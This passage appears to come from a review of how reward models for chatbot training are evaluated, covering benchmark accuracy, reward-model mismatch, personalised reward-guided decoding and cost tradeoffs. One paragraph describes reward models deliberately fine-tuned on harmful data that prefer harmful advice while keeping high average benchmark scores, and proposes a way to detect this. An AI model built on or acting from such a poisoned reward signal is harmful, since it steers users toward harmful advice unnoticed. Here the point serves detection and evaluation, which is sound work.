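Selecting one of 16 responses leaves the chatbot unchanged, so the reward model judges ordinary responses much like those in a benchmark. Selection also can't make any response more than 16 times as likely as it was. Training has no such limit. In the standard theory, with the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. Real training stops far short of that, but it can still lead the chatbot to produce responses unlike any in the benchmark.

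Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to a mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot. All three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly in training, with results of 54.5 to 56.4, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct started from the same base model. Two reward models built from Tulu but trained on different prompts also did worse, at 57.0 and 58.5. The nine good reward models that matched the chatbot in both starting model and prompts reached 59.5 to 60.7. Changing the penalty β for the mismatched models didn't close the gap.

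This is a useful warning, but it rests on five mismatched reward models and one chatbot, and the cause is unclear. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they started as, which may be related. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own chatbot's base model instead of downloading the reward model.

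Matched models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced equally good chatbots. This is encouraging in one respect, as it fits the observation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that good behaviour often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. However, the evaluation tasks may not have been sensitive enough to detect differences between the chatbots.

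A benchmark may predict training results better if it closely resembles the intended use. Ma and colleagues report that scores on Personalized RewardBench correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than scores on earlier personal benchmarks do. But they judged the outputs with the same kind of personal rubrics they had used to write the test pairs, which favours their own benchmark. The reward models also had no information about the user by default, so a high correlation doesn't show that adapting better to a person leads to better outputs for that person.

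### Personal rewards and generated text

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested that link with reward models adapted to new users. Training a separate chatbot for each user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding. As the language model writes, the program takes its most probable next words and chooses the one with the highest value of

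log probability of the word + w × reward for the text so far

where w sets the influence of the reward. This is hard for an ordinary reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and now has to score fragments.

The researchers first checked whether this combined score favours the response that the user preferred. On Reddit summaries, the reward model's own accuracy only weakly predicted how often it did, with a Kendall's correlation between 0.08 and 0.31. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

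They then built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred title for each abstract is the author's own, and the rejected one is another researcher's title for a similar abstract. This makes it possible to compare a generated title with one that the user really wrote. There were 126 new users with about 49 pairs each. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, gave these results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

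| Method | Reward model's accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no examples | – | 45.5 |
| Reward model shared by all users | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF, another personalised method | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Random examples of the user's titles in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Examples chosen for similarity | – | 48.9 |

Accuracy made no visible difference to the titles. Its correlation with ROUGE-1 across the reward methods was between −0.15 and −0.11, depending on the size of the language model. With only nine methods, correlations that small are indistinguishable from zero.

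Rezk and colleagues conclude that reward accuracy is broken for choosing personalised methods. The evidence from Pref-LaMP does not fully support this conclusion, because its pairs hardly test personal taste. In each pair, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. That would explain why a reward model with no information about the user scored 85%. This skill helps little in generating a title, since any reasonable title the language model writes will already fit the abstract.

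The reward may also have had almost no influence on the generated titles. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shared reward model, LoRe and a third method all got a ROUGE-1 score of 45.47, although their accuracies ranged from 66% to 85%. If the language model's own probabilities decided nearly every word, these methods would produce nearly the same titles. Repeating the test with random rewards, and with several values of w, would show whether the reward affected the titles.

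The study's evidence on circular evaluation is more convincing. The shared reward model scored the outputs it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, while ROUGE-1 improved by only half a point. As with Tien and colleagues' robots, a high score from a reward model is weak evidence of quality when the outputs were chosen to score well on that model. FSPO's win rates avoid this problem because GPT-4o or people judged the generated text.

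Putting similar examples in the prompt worked best with the larger language models. Rezk and colleagues claim a lead of three to five points over the best reward method, but in their detailed results the lead is 1.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 2.9 with 7 billion. With the two smaller models, the best reward methods were about 1.5 points ahead. Some of the gain probably comes from vocabulary, because researchers reuse technical terms in their titles. A test with example titles from another researcher in the same field would separate the effect of vocabulary from that of personal style.

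### Accuracy as a cheap first test

Despite these failures, pairwise or best-of-four accuracy is a sensible first test because it is quick and can rule out the worst reward models. According to Malik and colleagues, *RewardBench 2* takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. LMArena puts the cost of training a chatbot with a reward model at up to millions of dollars. The two reward models with benchmark scores below 40 were poor for training.

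But a good average can hide a serious fault. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models deliberately fine-tuned on harmful data. Two of them preferred harmful advice in 86 to 97% of held-out pairs, but their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and were still higher than that of an unmodified reward model built from Qwen. Reporting the lowest category score as well as the average would help if one of the categories covers the fault.

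After the accuracy test, a developer can have the reward model choose the best of several responses from the chatbot it will train, then ask people or an independent judge to rate the choices. Increasing the number of responses from 4 to 16 to 64 makes the test harder. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the independent ratings start to fall, it has begun to choose responses that it overrates. A short training run can then check for problems that appear only under stronger optimisation. For a personalised reward model, the person who supplied the examples should rate the choices.

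### When a smaller, less accurate model is the better choice

A reward model that is less accurate than a strong language model can still be more useful because it takes less compute to run. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, each reward model had to score 128,000 responses. At the speeds that Malik and colleagues report, this would take roughly two and a half hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and nine hours for one with 70 billion, if the responses were of similar length and the hardware were the same.

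A reward model scores each response once, so choosing among 32 responses takes 32 scores. A judge that compares two responses at a time needs at least 31 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 496. The judge can instead rate each response separately, but Malik and colleagues found that judges often give several responses the same rating. In few-shot use, a judge also needs the user's examples in its prompt, while a method that stores the user's taste as a few weights does not.

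The loss of accuracy can be modest. On LMArena's hard prompts, GPT-4o chose the preferred response 67.7% of the time and Athene-RM-8B chose it 64.6% of the time. On pairs of right and wrong answers from five benchmarks, Athene-RM-8B averaged 62%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o-mini and 68% for Claude 3.5.

A cheaper model can also make up for lower accuracy by considering more responses. Take the invented language model and reward model from the comparison of score gaps, with accuracies of 78% and 68%, and suppose that half of a chatbot's responses are right. If the language model chooses between two responses, the result is right 64% of the time:

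0.25 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.64

The 0.25 is the chance that both responses are right, and the 0.5 is the chance that exactly one is. With two responses, the reward model picks a right one only 59% of the time. With four, if it compares two pairs and then the winners, it picks a right one 68% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes in the second round are unrelated to those in the first. But a wrong answer that won its first comparison because of an inflated score will probably win the next one too, so the true gain is smaller. Generating the extra responses also costs money. The cheaper model is a good choice if its mistakes follow no pattern and generating responses is inexpensive, but not if it consistently gives high scores to a particular kind of bad answer.
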